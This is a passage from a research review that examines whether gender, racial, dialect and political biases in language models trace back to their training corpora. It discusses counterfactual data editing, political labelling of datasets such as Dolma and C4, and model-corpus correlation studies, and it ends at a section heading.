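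The 28 models met this standard on only 9% to 41% of the sentences. In the example above, 22 of the models preferred "he". Applying a stricter limit to the words hardly helped, changing the share of unbiased results on the shortest sentences by at most 1.33 percentage points. Belem and colleagues conclude that the preference may not be a simple effect of the pre-training data.

But the data could still produce a preference in such sentences. If we write out the two PMI terms, the frequency of w cancels:

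δ(w) = log [p(w, "she") / p(w, "he")] − log [p("she") / p("he")]

The second term corrects for how common the pronouns are overall. In a corpus with five times as many "he"s as "she"s, a word with a score of zero still appears with "he" five times as often as with "she". A model that had learned this corpus perfectly would prefer "he" in a neutral sentence and would count as biased. Real corpora can be this uneven. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of five and a half times as many masculine as feminine pronouns in the training data of Google's PaLM. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) also found more male than female words in two much smaller corpora, and the models trained on them leaned male.

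But the overall frequency of pronouns can't explain all the results. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model favoured "she" by 21 percentage points on the new short sentences and "he" by 55 points on filtered WinoBias sentences, although both preferences came from the same corpus. The filter considers only the most strongly gendered word in a sentence, so several weak associations may add up, or ChatGPT's style may have affected the new sentences. The experiment is evidence against the idea that models simply follow strongly gendered words, but it doesn't rule out the training text as the source of the bias. Belem and colleagues did not change any training text.

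### Rewriting text about race

Few researchers have edited pre-training text and measured racial bias. The most thorough experiment is by Qian and colleagues, who paid crowd workers to change the gender, race or age group mentioned in 98,583 passages. For example, "a black Austin Powers" became "an Asian Austin Powers". The researchers then trained a program on these examples and used it to change demographic words throughout the training corpus of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Finally, they trained a model called FairBERTa from scratch on the rewritten text, with one version using the full 160 gigabytes and another using a 16-gigabyte part.

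| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |

HolisticBias swaps one descriptive term for another in otherwise identical sentences and counts how often the model's probabilities differ significantly, so a lower score means less bias. On this test, gender bias fell sharply with the smaller corpus, while racial bias fell only a little with either. On CrowS-Pairs, racial bias stayed the same with the smaller corpus and rose with the larger one. The comparison on the larger, 160-gigabyte corpus is less controlled, because Qian and colleagues used the published RoBERTa instead of training their own.

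The rise on CrowS-Pairs may be noise. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) gives scores for successive checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The race score was 53% before any training, 43% after 300 steps, 62% after 40,000 and 57% after 66,200. The four-point difference between the two larger models is small compared with these swings. The gender score went from 57% to 67% over the same period. An untrained model cannot have learned any stereotypes, so the initial 57% for gender must come from the test itself, and measuring from 50% would overstate what the model learned.

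Race is also harder to edit than gender. English pronouns are common and mark gender, but they don't mark race. Only 14.7% of the crowd workers' rewrites concerned race or ethnicity, against 70% for gender. Word lists for race often leave out "black" and "white" because they usually refer to colours, and the substitutes can be crude. The datasets for *GRADIEND* (2025), a method for locating and changing biases inside a model, include swaps between "Asia", "Africa" and "Europe" as stand-ins for Asian, Black and White people. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a side experiment that replaced words for one race with random words for another, and warns that names may be a poor indicator of race. The weak results for race may therefore be due to poor edits. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection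 and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find web passages about particular groups and classify how favourably the passages describe those groups, which could make more precise edits possible.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Much of the evidence on race in language models comes from experiments that changed the prompt rather than the training text. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models short texts in African American English or standard American English. In one set, the two versions meant the same thing, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of various adjectives as the next word. They called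 the results covert stereotypes because the prompts never mentioned race. To measure overt stereotypes, they asked about African Americans directly.

The models associated African American English with words such as "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant". These associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in American participants since 1933. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of the others.

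To examine the effect of post-training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of overt stereotypes about African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of covert stereotypes did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). Post-training seems to have changed what the model said about African Americans but not how it judged people who wrote in their dialect. However, the two models may differ in more than human feedback, so this was not a controlled experiment.

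Models several generations newer still show this prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, and 16 rated the writers as less intelligent. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 showed the largest difference between the adjectives they assigned to speakers of the two dialects.

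The contrast between overt and covert prejudice is less certain. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias, contrary to earlier work. Naming a dialect isn't the same as asking about African Americans, but post-training evidently doesn't always suppress the prejudice when a prompt makes the subject explicit.

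Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the covert prejudice comes from web text, which includes parodies of African American English. Developers filter out openly racist pages and train models not to repeat racist claims, but they take no comparable steps against prejudice about dialect. This explanation is plausible, but Hofmann and colleagues did not test it by changing a corpus. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to the dialect's rarity as another possible cause, since it appears in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. The paper also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during RLHF, tend to give lower scores to text in the dialect, so post-training may add to the bias.

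*StereoTales* (2026) finds that models from different providers share many harmful stereotypes, and attributes this to shared pre-training data and similar post-training. This similarity doesn't settle the question either, because comparing finished models can't separate the effects of pre-training data from those of post-training.

The causal evidence is strong for gender and occupation. Two teams edited the pre-training text of different model families, one early in training and one at the end, and bias fell as they had predicted. Their experiments don't explain all of the bias, but they show that the text contributes to it. An equally strong claim about political lean would need the same kind of experiment. The evidence for race is weaker. FairBERTa was trained on edited text, but its results were small and inconsistent, and no equivalent experiment exists yet for the best-documented racial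 bias, prejudice against African American English. Researchers could remove the parodies from a corpus, or add ordinary writing in the dialect, then retrain a model and repeat Hofmann and colleagues' test.

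## What political content do training datasets contain?

Researchers could change the gender in a corpus because pronouns are easy to find, but political text is harder to identify. Web pages aren't labelled as political or by which side they favour, so someone has to classify them, and most developers don't let outsiders see the pages they train on. The first claim in the data-centric argument, that corpora contain more text from one political side than the other, therefore rests on a few open datasets and how researchers have classified them.

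### What dataset documentation covers

Two proposals from 2018 set out how to document a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and how others should use it. One question is whether the data reveal sensitive information, such as people's political opinions. This question is meant to protect the people in the data, and a developer could answer it without knowing whether the text as a whole favours the left or the right. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, specifically for language data. These describe the writers by characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and native language, but not by their politics.

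Web text usually comes without that kind of information about its authors, as Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They studied the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers had filtered from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google trained its T5 model on C4, and C4 later made up 12.5% of the training text for its LaMDA model, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. Without author information, Dodge and colleagues recorded which websites the text came from and examined both its content and what the filters had removed.

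Google's patent site contributed the most text to C4, and news sites and Wikipedia also ranked high. Servers in the United States hosted about 51% of the pages. India has one of the largest English-speaking populations but hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Hosting location is only a rough guide to where authors live, but a model trained on C4 probably learns about politics mostly from American text.

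One of C4's filters drops every page that contains any word from a public list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues found that it disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. The filter removed 8% of documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion), since longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Pages about LGBTQ+ identities probably support LGBTQ+ rights more often than they oppose them, so the filter may have made C4 less left-leaning than the unfiltered pages. This is only a guess, because Dodge and colleagues did not measure political lean.

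"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" measured an ethnic bias in both the C4 corpus and a question-answering model. The model was given 294,000 questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Its answers tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles. An average for a whole corpus can therefore hide large differences between publishers, which also matters when measuring political content.

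### Whose writing do quality filters prefer?

Many developers also filter for quality by training a classifier to tell reference texts from random web pages, then keeping the pages that most resemble the reference texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter's reference texts were books, Wikipedia, and pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 43% of Reddit users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative. The ten most common sites in an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection include the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times. The Daily Mail is the only one of the ten with a clear reputation for leaning right.

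Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to papers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Scores also varied by topic. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, after adjusting for length and pronouns.

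A filter like this probably increases the proportion of political text in a corpus. It might also tilt the corpus to the left, because cities and highly educated areas in the United States tend to vote Democratic, but this is only an inference from where the schools are. The filter is more likely to keep articles about Trump, but those articles may support or oppose him, and we would have to read the documents that end up in the corpus to find out which kind it keeps more often.

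### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Researchers could study the political content of training data once some developers published their corpora. Dodge and colleagues put C4 online with a searchable index, and other teams built search tools for the training data of BLOOM and other open models. Researchers have used one of these tools to collect documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases. Searching works well for a chosen topic, but researchers need a random sample to estimate how much of the whole corpus is political.

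Ceron and colleagues drew such samples from six datasets. Four were pre-training corpora: Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, used to train OLMo 3; the Pile, used for Pythia; and RefinedWeb, used for the Falcon models. The other two were the SFT and DPO data for OLMo 3. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes filtering Common Crawl with a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and leaving out Wikipedia, because the developers expected to combine the result with curated sources.

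Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left, neutral or right. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary, political positions, and which aspects of an issue the text covered or omitted. "Left" meant a clear bias towards Democratic or progressive views, and "right" a clear bias towards Republican or conservative ones. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

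In the latest version of the paper, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in the four pre-training corpora. In the two post-training datasets the ratios are 6.28 and 4.46. Figures for the previous generation, OLMo 2, show how small the political share is:

| OLMo 2 dataset | Documents sampled | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (pre-training) | 299,915 | 12,790 (4.3%) | 4,644 (1.5%) | 2.8 |
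| Dolmino (end of pre-training) | 200,000 | 10,537 (5.3%) | 3,374 (1.7%) | 3.1 |
| SFT | 193,447 | 2,863 (1.5%) | 242 (0.13%) | 11.8 |
| DPO | 313,609 | 5,792 (1.8%) | 920 (0.29%) | 6.3 |

About 94% of the documents in the Dolma sample counted as neutral. Post-training data contain an even smaller share of political text, but that text is more one-sided.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents in the corpora often cover the same subjects, such as elections, policing, war and climate change. Ceron and colleagues compared the twenty most common topics in the left-leaning and right-leaning documents of Dolma 3. LGBTQ rights and gender equality were only on the left-leaning list, while Christianity and tax legislation were only on the right-leaning one. In an earlier version, the sources they identified included blogs and newspapers.

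In the SFT data, by contrast, several of the common topics have keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respectful", alongside "user" and "assistant". These seem to be conversations in which an assistant responds to requests about social groups. A model's refusal to repeat a stereotype may count as left-leaning under the prompt, although many conservatives would not object to it. This could partly explain the high ratios in post-training data, though Ceron and colleagues did not test it.

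The ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents have also changed across the paper's three versions. The first covered only the data for OLMo 2. The second added the Pile and RefinedWeb, and gave ratios from 2.3 to 12. The third made OLMo 3 the main subject and used newer models as classifiers, and its highest ratio is about half the earlier maximum. Because the datasets and the classifiers changed together, we can't tell how much of the fall reflects the text itself. All three versions found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset, so the direction of the imbalance is much better established than its size.

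### How reliable are the labels?

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifiers on news articles. Two annotators with postgraduate training in relevant subjects had rated each article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a third person had resolved disagreements. The test used 1,148 left-leaning, 1,148 neutral and 627 right-leaning articles. Precision is the proportion of a model's labels that were correct, and recall is the proportion of articles of each kind that it found:

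| Label | Qwen precision | Qwen recall | Gemma precision | Gemma recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Neutral | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Each model missed half of the left-leaning articles but only about 30% of the right-leaning ones. Calculating from the table, we find that Qwen labelled roughly 674 articles left and 561 right, a ratio of 1.2, and that Gemma's ratio was about 1.4. The human ratio was 1.8, so each classifier understated the left-leaning majority on this test. Perhaps the models treat moderately progressive writing as neutral because they lean left themselves. If they make the same mistake on web pages, the true imbalance in the corpora is larger than Ceron and colleagues reported.

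But errors on neutral documents could have the opposite effect. Qwen labelled 10% of the neutral news articles as partisan. The error rate must be lower for recipes and computer code, but neutral documents are so common that even a low rate matters. Suppose 100 documents contain 3 left-leaning, 2 right-leaning and 95 neutral ones, and the classifier wrongly labels 2% of the neutral documents as left-leaning. It would find 4.9 left-leaning documents for every 2 right-leaning ones, so a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as 2.45. A test set that is 39% neutral news articles can't rule this out, because the corpora are more than 90% neutral and mostly aren't news.

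The prompt may make such errors more likely. It lists "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, but "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, which a lawyer would use on a website without political intent. The prompt also defines left and right by American parties, and those definitions don't fit some of the text in Dolma well, such as text about Indian politics.

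Language models have other weaknesses as annotators. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which people judged whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral, sometimes knowing which party had made them. The party's name biased the human annotators only when the party was extreme, but it biased the models for centre-left and centre-right parties as well. A classifier may also judge an article by its publisher instead of its argument. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, found that all the existing models they tested did this, even though researchers had trained those models only to predict bias. Qwen and Gemma had no such training, but they have probably seen plenty of text from well-known outlets and about those outlets' reputations.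 Labelling individual articles by hand, as Ceron and colleagues' annotators did, at least lets researchers detect the problem, since an outlet's articles don't all lean the same way.

The "neutral" label covers both text with no political content, such as a recipe, and balanced political text, such as an even-handed report on an election. Ceron and colleagues grouped 30,000 neutral documents by topic, 5,000 from each dataset. The largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. One group, "Government and Elections", had 658 documents, or 2.2% of the total. That is a small share of neutral text, but it is not small next to the 6% of Dolma documents labelled left or right in the OLMo 2 sample, so a model may learn a good deal about politics from text that favours neither side.

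One remedy is to determine whether a document is political before classifying its lean. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) treats these as separate tasks. The best existing classifier for detecting political texts did very well on every dataset except a collection of news articles from Common Crawl. The researchers had marked all of those articles as political because the collection came with labels for political lean, so some of the apparent errors may be correct classifications of nonpolitical articles.

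Finally, Ceron and colleagues counted documents, but models train on tokens. A short blog comment and a 5,000-word essay each count once. If right-leaning documents were on average twice as long as left-leaning ones, a 2-to-1 ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be an even balance in tokens. There is no particular reason to expect that difference in length, but the blocklist in C4 shows how far document and token counts can diverge.

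### Counting news outlets instead

Ceron and colleagues also estimated the imbalance from web addresses, which doesn't require a model to judge the text. They called an outlet left-leaning if their annotators had rated more of its articles left than right, and right-leaning otherwise. This gave 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets. They then counted how many documents in three of the corpora came from each group:

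| Corpus | From left-leaning outlets | From right-leaning outlets | Left share of matched documents | Left share, adjusted for number of outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 1.34% | 0.22% | 85.9% | 62% |
| Dolma 3 | 1.09% | 0.20% | 84.6% | 60% |
| Dolmino 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 79.9% | 52% |

Of the outlets on the list, 79% lean left, so the unadjusted shares partly reflect the makeup of the list. In the second version of the paper, Ceron and colleagues corrected for this by giving the outlets on each side equal total weight. The last column applies the same correction to the newer counts by dividing each side's documents by its number of outlets. The left share falls to around 60% in two of the corpora and close to half in Dolmino 3.

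Which column is right depends on how well the list represents American news outlets. If there really are far more left-leaning outlets, a model sees far more left-leaning news, and the unadjusted figure describes its training text better. If the list omits many right-leaning outlets, the unadjusted figure is too high. The check is also not fully independent of the classifier, although Ceron and colleagues call it "classifier-free". They describe restricting it to documents that their classifier had labelled left or right, but then give the results as shares of all documents. The check supports the finding that left-leaning text predominates, but adds little evidence about the size of the imbalance.

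### Social and economic issues

The overall ratio may also hide differences between issues. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) covers 15 politically sensitive topics in C4. Language models classified the text while taking on different personas, so that the result would not depend on one political perspective. The researchers also used equivalence tests, which can provide evidence that any imbalance is small. Failing to find an imbalance with an ordinary significance test does not provide that evidence.

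They found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. The text on LGBTQ rights leaned progressive even though C4's blocklist had disproportionately removed text about LGBTQ+ people. Some of the imbalance could come from how researchers find relevant text, though. Opponents of abortion are less likely than supporters to use the phrase "abortion rights", so a search based on the names of these topics would find more text by supporters.

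Ceron and colleagues' counts conflict with the finding on economics. In their sample of the OLMo 2 pre-training corpus, 2,134 documents opposed free-market policies and 681 supported them (a stance score of −0.52). On a liberal society, which includes gender equality and LGBTQ rights, 4,219 documents were in favour and 1,137 against (a score of 0.58). By this measure, the economic lean is almost as strong as the social one. The corpora, topics and classifiers all differ, so the disagreement may have several causes. Documents on immigration were much more evenly divided, with 588 opposing restrictions and 413 supporting them.

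These results mostly concern English text. Chinese-language corpora also contain state media, which raises the separate question of whether governments influence models through the text they publish.

### Websites that block AI crawlers

Training corpora are changing because many websites now refuse to let AI companies collect their text. A site can list the crawlers it wants to exclude in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the main AI companies' crawlers have generally respected it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked these files for 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. It found that 58% of neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

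If those figures are representative, newer corpora should contain a smaller share of centrist news and a larger share of right-leaning news. But the difference between left and right nearly disappears under another measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined about 15,000 websites with scores based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. GPTBot was blocked by 18.5% of sites with balanced audiences, compared with 7.3% of sites with strongly Democratic audiences and 7.0% of those with strongly Republican ones.

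The second measure may be more reliable. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) criticises researchers for treating the website's ratings as plain data, when the ratings involve a great deal of interpretation that papers seldom discuss. By both measures, sites in the middle block crawlers more often than partisan ones.

The effect on training data is less clear. In FineWeb, a widely used corpus filtered from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between the 2020 and 2025 releases. Under Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, the right-leaning partisan share grew faster (from 19.3% to 24.8%) than the left-leaning share (from 18.9% to 22.4%). But the paper's discussion section, which compares the periods before and after 2023, gives much larger increases that are hard to reconcile with these figures, and the increase is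 larger for the left (54.6%) than for the right (43.5%). The paper therefore provides some evidence that partisan text is becoming more common in web corpora, but not that the balance between left and right is shifting.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the change. A newspaper that blocks some crawlers can also still end up in some models' training data. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and the Washington Post, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other companies' crawlers, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti connect with licensing agreements. The political mix of news in a commercial model's training data may therefore depend on which publishers its developer has paid, and researchers can't learn that from open corpora.

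### What developers must disclose

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template covers both pre-training and post-training data. In it, developers name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources such as licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

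California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires a general description of the datasets, including their sources or owners, approximate size, collection dates, and whether they contain personal information or synthetic data. It doesn't require a list of domains.

Neither law requires developers to report on political content. Researchers could at least use the European list of domains to check which news outlets a company had scraped and compare their political ratings, much as Ceron and colleagues did. But the template doesn't require developers to state how much text came from each domain, so a small local paper and a national one could look alike. A list of domains also can't show the politics of text from a blogging platform or a forum, where people with different political views write under the same address.

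Domain lists are least useful for post-training data, where Ceron and colleagues found the most one-sided political text. They could not include the SFT and DPO data in their count of news outlets because example conversations have no web address. Outside researchers would need a random sample of documents to measure the political balance of a commercial model's post-training data, and neither law requires a company to provide one.

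## Do models take the positions that predominate in their training data?

If a model learns its political positions from a corpus, it should favour the policies that most of the corpus's political text favours. Researchers can check this with open models by scoring the data and the model on the same list of issues, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Two teams have published detailed comparisons of this kind, and both found substantial correlations. But a high correlation can arise in several ways even if the model didn't learn its positions from the corpus.

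### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with five training corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases about subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. The cases came from a survey by the political scientists Stephen Jessee, Neil Malhotra and Maya Sen, who had asked at least 1,500 people about each. One question was whether states could prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had ruled that they could not, and 77.4% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed. The survey allowed Xu and colleagues to compare each model with the American public, both parties and the Court, as well as with training text.

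The researchers asked each model every survey question in three formats, with the two options in both orders, and sampled each version five times. A model's score for a case was the share of its 30 answers that supported the Court's ruling. The prompts forced a choice, with instructions such as "Respond solely with A or B", which is also a weakness of many Political Compass results.

Scoring the corpora took more steps:

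1. They searched each corpus for documents containing keywords about the case and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, the keywords were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees".
2. They dropped documents that were too long for the model that would rate them. For Dolma, this left between 57 and 2,005 documents per case.
3. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported an opinion about the case, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive), or marked it as unrelated.
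4. They averaged the ratings for each case and converted the average to a number between 0 and 1.

Two of the models were versions of OLMo, which was trained on Dolma. Across cases, their scores correlated with Dolma's at 0.63 for the Instruct version and 0.57 for the SFT version (p < 0.001 for both). These correlations are moderate, and Dolma's scores account for less than half of the variation in the models' scores, about 40% for Instruct and 32% for SFT.

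For the other six models, the comparison is less direct. Meta did not train Llama 3 on RedPajama, for example, but Xu and colleagues treated that corpus as the nearest public substitute for Llama 3's training data. The training data for GPT-4o and Google's Gemma are unknown. Still, all the models except BLOOMZ and T0 correlated significantly with three of the corpora: Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR.

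The models' answers matched public opinion less well. Only Llama 3 70B and T0 had a significant correlation with any group of survey respondents. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.48 with Democrats and at 0.53 with RedPajama, which might suggest that it was closer to the corpus. But both figures come from the same 32 answers, so an ordinary test for comparing two independent correlations would be wrong here. Xu and colleagues used the Williams test, which takes the overlap into account:

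t = (a − b) √[(n − 1)(1 + c)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4]

K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc

Here a is the model's correlation with the corpus, b is its correlation with the respondents, c is the correlation between the corpus and the respondents, and n is the number of cases. With 32 cases, t has to be above about 2 for the difference between a and b to be significant. If we put in Llama's two correlations, 0.53 and 0.48, and suppose that c is 0.3, t is only 0.28, so the difference could easily be noise. Xu and colleagues also found no significant difference for Llama. For GPT-4o and the two OLMo models, however, the correlations with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR were significantly stronger than those with the human groups.

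BLOOMZ and T0 didn't fit the pattern. BLOOMZ didn't correlate significantly with any of the corpora Xu and colleagues compared it with. They suggest that its politics may come from text in other languages, since BLOOMZ is multilingual and those corpora are in English. Among the corpora, T0 correlated most strongly with C4, the closest match to its training text, but that correlation wasn't significant. Its only significant correlation was with the public as a whole. The Williams test showed that T0 was closer to the public than to the Court, but couldn't establish whether it was closer to the public than to any of the corpora.

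Xu and colleagues also looked for a link with OLMo's post-training data and found none. This is weak evidence against a link, because few of the post-training documents concerned the cases. They found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in the SFT data and for 10 in the preference data.

### How far can we trust the corpus scores?

The weakest part of the study is the scoring of the corpora. Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a research assistant's ratings of the same documents, compared with 0.76 between two human annotators on a smaller set. That is reasonable for individual documents, but some of the averages are hard to believe. In *Trump v. Vance*, the Court allowed a state prosecutor to seek the president's financial records, and 85.5% of Democrats agreed with the ruling. The documents from Dolma averaged 1.51, which would mean that they strongly opposed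 it. Such strong opposition would be strange in web text, since left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus that Ceron and colleagues sampled.

One possible explanation is that Xu and colleagues scored some cases in the wrong direction. Their published example of a rating prompt is for judging whether a document supports the opinion that state and local governments should be able to ban handguns. The example concerns *McDonald v. Chicago*, in which the Court decided the opposite. The researchers may have reversed such ratings before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, the true correlations could be higher or lower than the published ones.

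The researchers repeatedly recalculated the averages with a fifth of the documents left out, and the results barely changed, so no small group of documents determined the averages. But every repetition drew on the same search results, so this check doesn't show whether other keywords would have found documents with different politics.

The comparison is also partly circular, because Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was one of the eight models tested. If Llama's own positions affected its ratings, the corpora would appear to match Llama and any other model with similar positions. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee) investigates whether political bias affects how language models classify stances. Ceron and colleagues also used language models to judge their documents, so the same doubt applies to their study.

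### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues compared models and data on eight broad policy issues, such as environmental protection and restrictions on migration. They scored the models using 239 statements from voting-advice applications in seven European countries. Experts had linked each statement to one or more of the issues. For instance, a model that agrees childcare should be free for at least three days a week counts as supporting a larger welfare state.

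With 2,160 answers per statement, they first calculated a stance score r for each statement, then combined the scores for each issue:

position on an issue = Σ |r| (a × r) / Σ |r|

The value of a is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The weight |r| gives more influence to statements on which the model answered consistently. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on one statement about welfare and −0.1 on another, and a is 1 for both. The simple average is 0.4, but the weighted position is (0.81 − 0.01)/1.0 = 0.8. Weighting is sensible if a score near zero only means that the model was answering at random, but it makes models' positions look stronger than a simple average would.

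To measure stances in the training data, Ceron and colleagues had a language model judge whether each document supported, opposed or took no position on each issue, then calculated each dataset's stance scores from the counts. They tested two models as classifiers on 200 documents with human labels. On average, 77% of Qwen3.6-27B's labels and 78% of GPT-5.4-mini's were correct, as measured by precision. Both did worst on law and order, at 69%.

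The latest version of their paper gives document counts for the OLMo 2 datasets and for the Pile, from which we can calculate the scores:

| Policy issue | Side that supports it | Dolma | The Pile | OLMo 2 SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | Left | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Expanded environmental protection | Left | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
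| Liberal society | Left | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Law and order | Right | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Liberal (free-market) economic policy | Right | −0.52 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Restrictive financial policy | Right | −0.56 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 |

The data favour the left-wing position on all eight issues, and the OLMo 2 models broadly did too. They supported the four left-wing policies and opposed free-market economics, restrictive financial policy and restrictive migration policy. They had almost no preference on law and order. The base models mostly took the same sides, though Pythia slightly favoured restricting migration, and they answered much less consistently.

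In the latest version, which is mainly about OLMo 3, the correlation between a model's positions and those of its training data averages 0.88. The lowest is 0.66, for Pythia and the Pile, which is not statistically significant. The second version gives similar figures for OLMo 2. The last column of this table is our own calculation, using a standard approximation for the uncertainty of a correlation:

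| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | Dolma | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 2 base | Dolmino | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 2 after SFT | SFT data | 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | DPO data | 0.92 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 base | RefinedWeb | 0.82 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| Pythia base | The Pile | 0.63 | −0.13 to 0.92 |

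The intervals are wide because each correlation rests on only eight issues. Asking every question 2,160 times measures the model's position on each issue more precisely, but it doesn't add any issues. By comparison, Caliskan and colleagues used 50 occupations when they reported a correlation of 0.90 between word embeddings and employment. The average of 0.88 is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because five of the seven rows in the table are for versions of one model and so aren't independent.

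Ceron and colleagues have become more cautious about what the correlations mean. In the second version of their paper, they described the models' political bias as rooted in their training data, although they acknowledged that correlation does not establish causality. In the latest version, they describe the relationship as an association.

*From Data to Model in Bias* counts political text in C4 and also compares the corpus with models' responses. It concludes that political bias in web text can carry over into what models write. Like the other two studies, it makes this comparison without changing the corpus, so its results are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

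### The same policy, different questions

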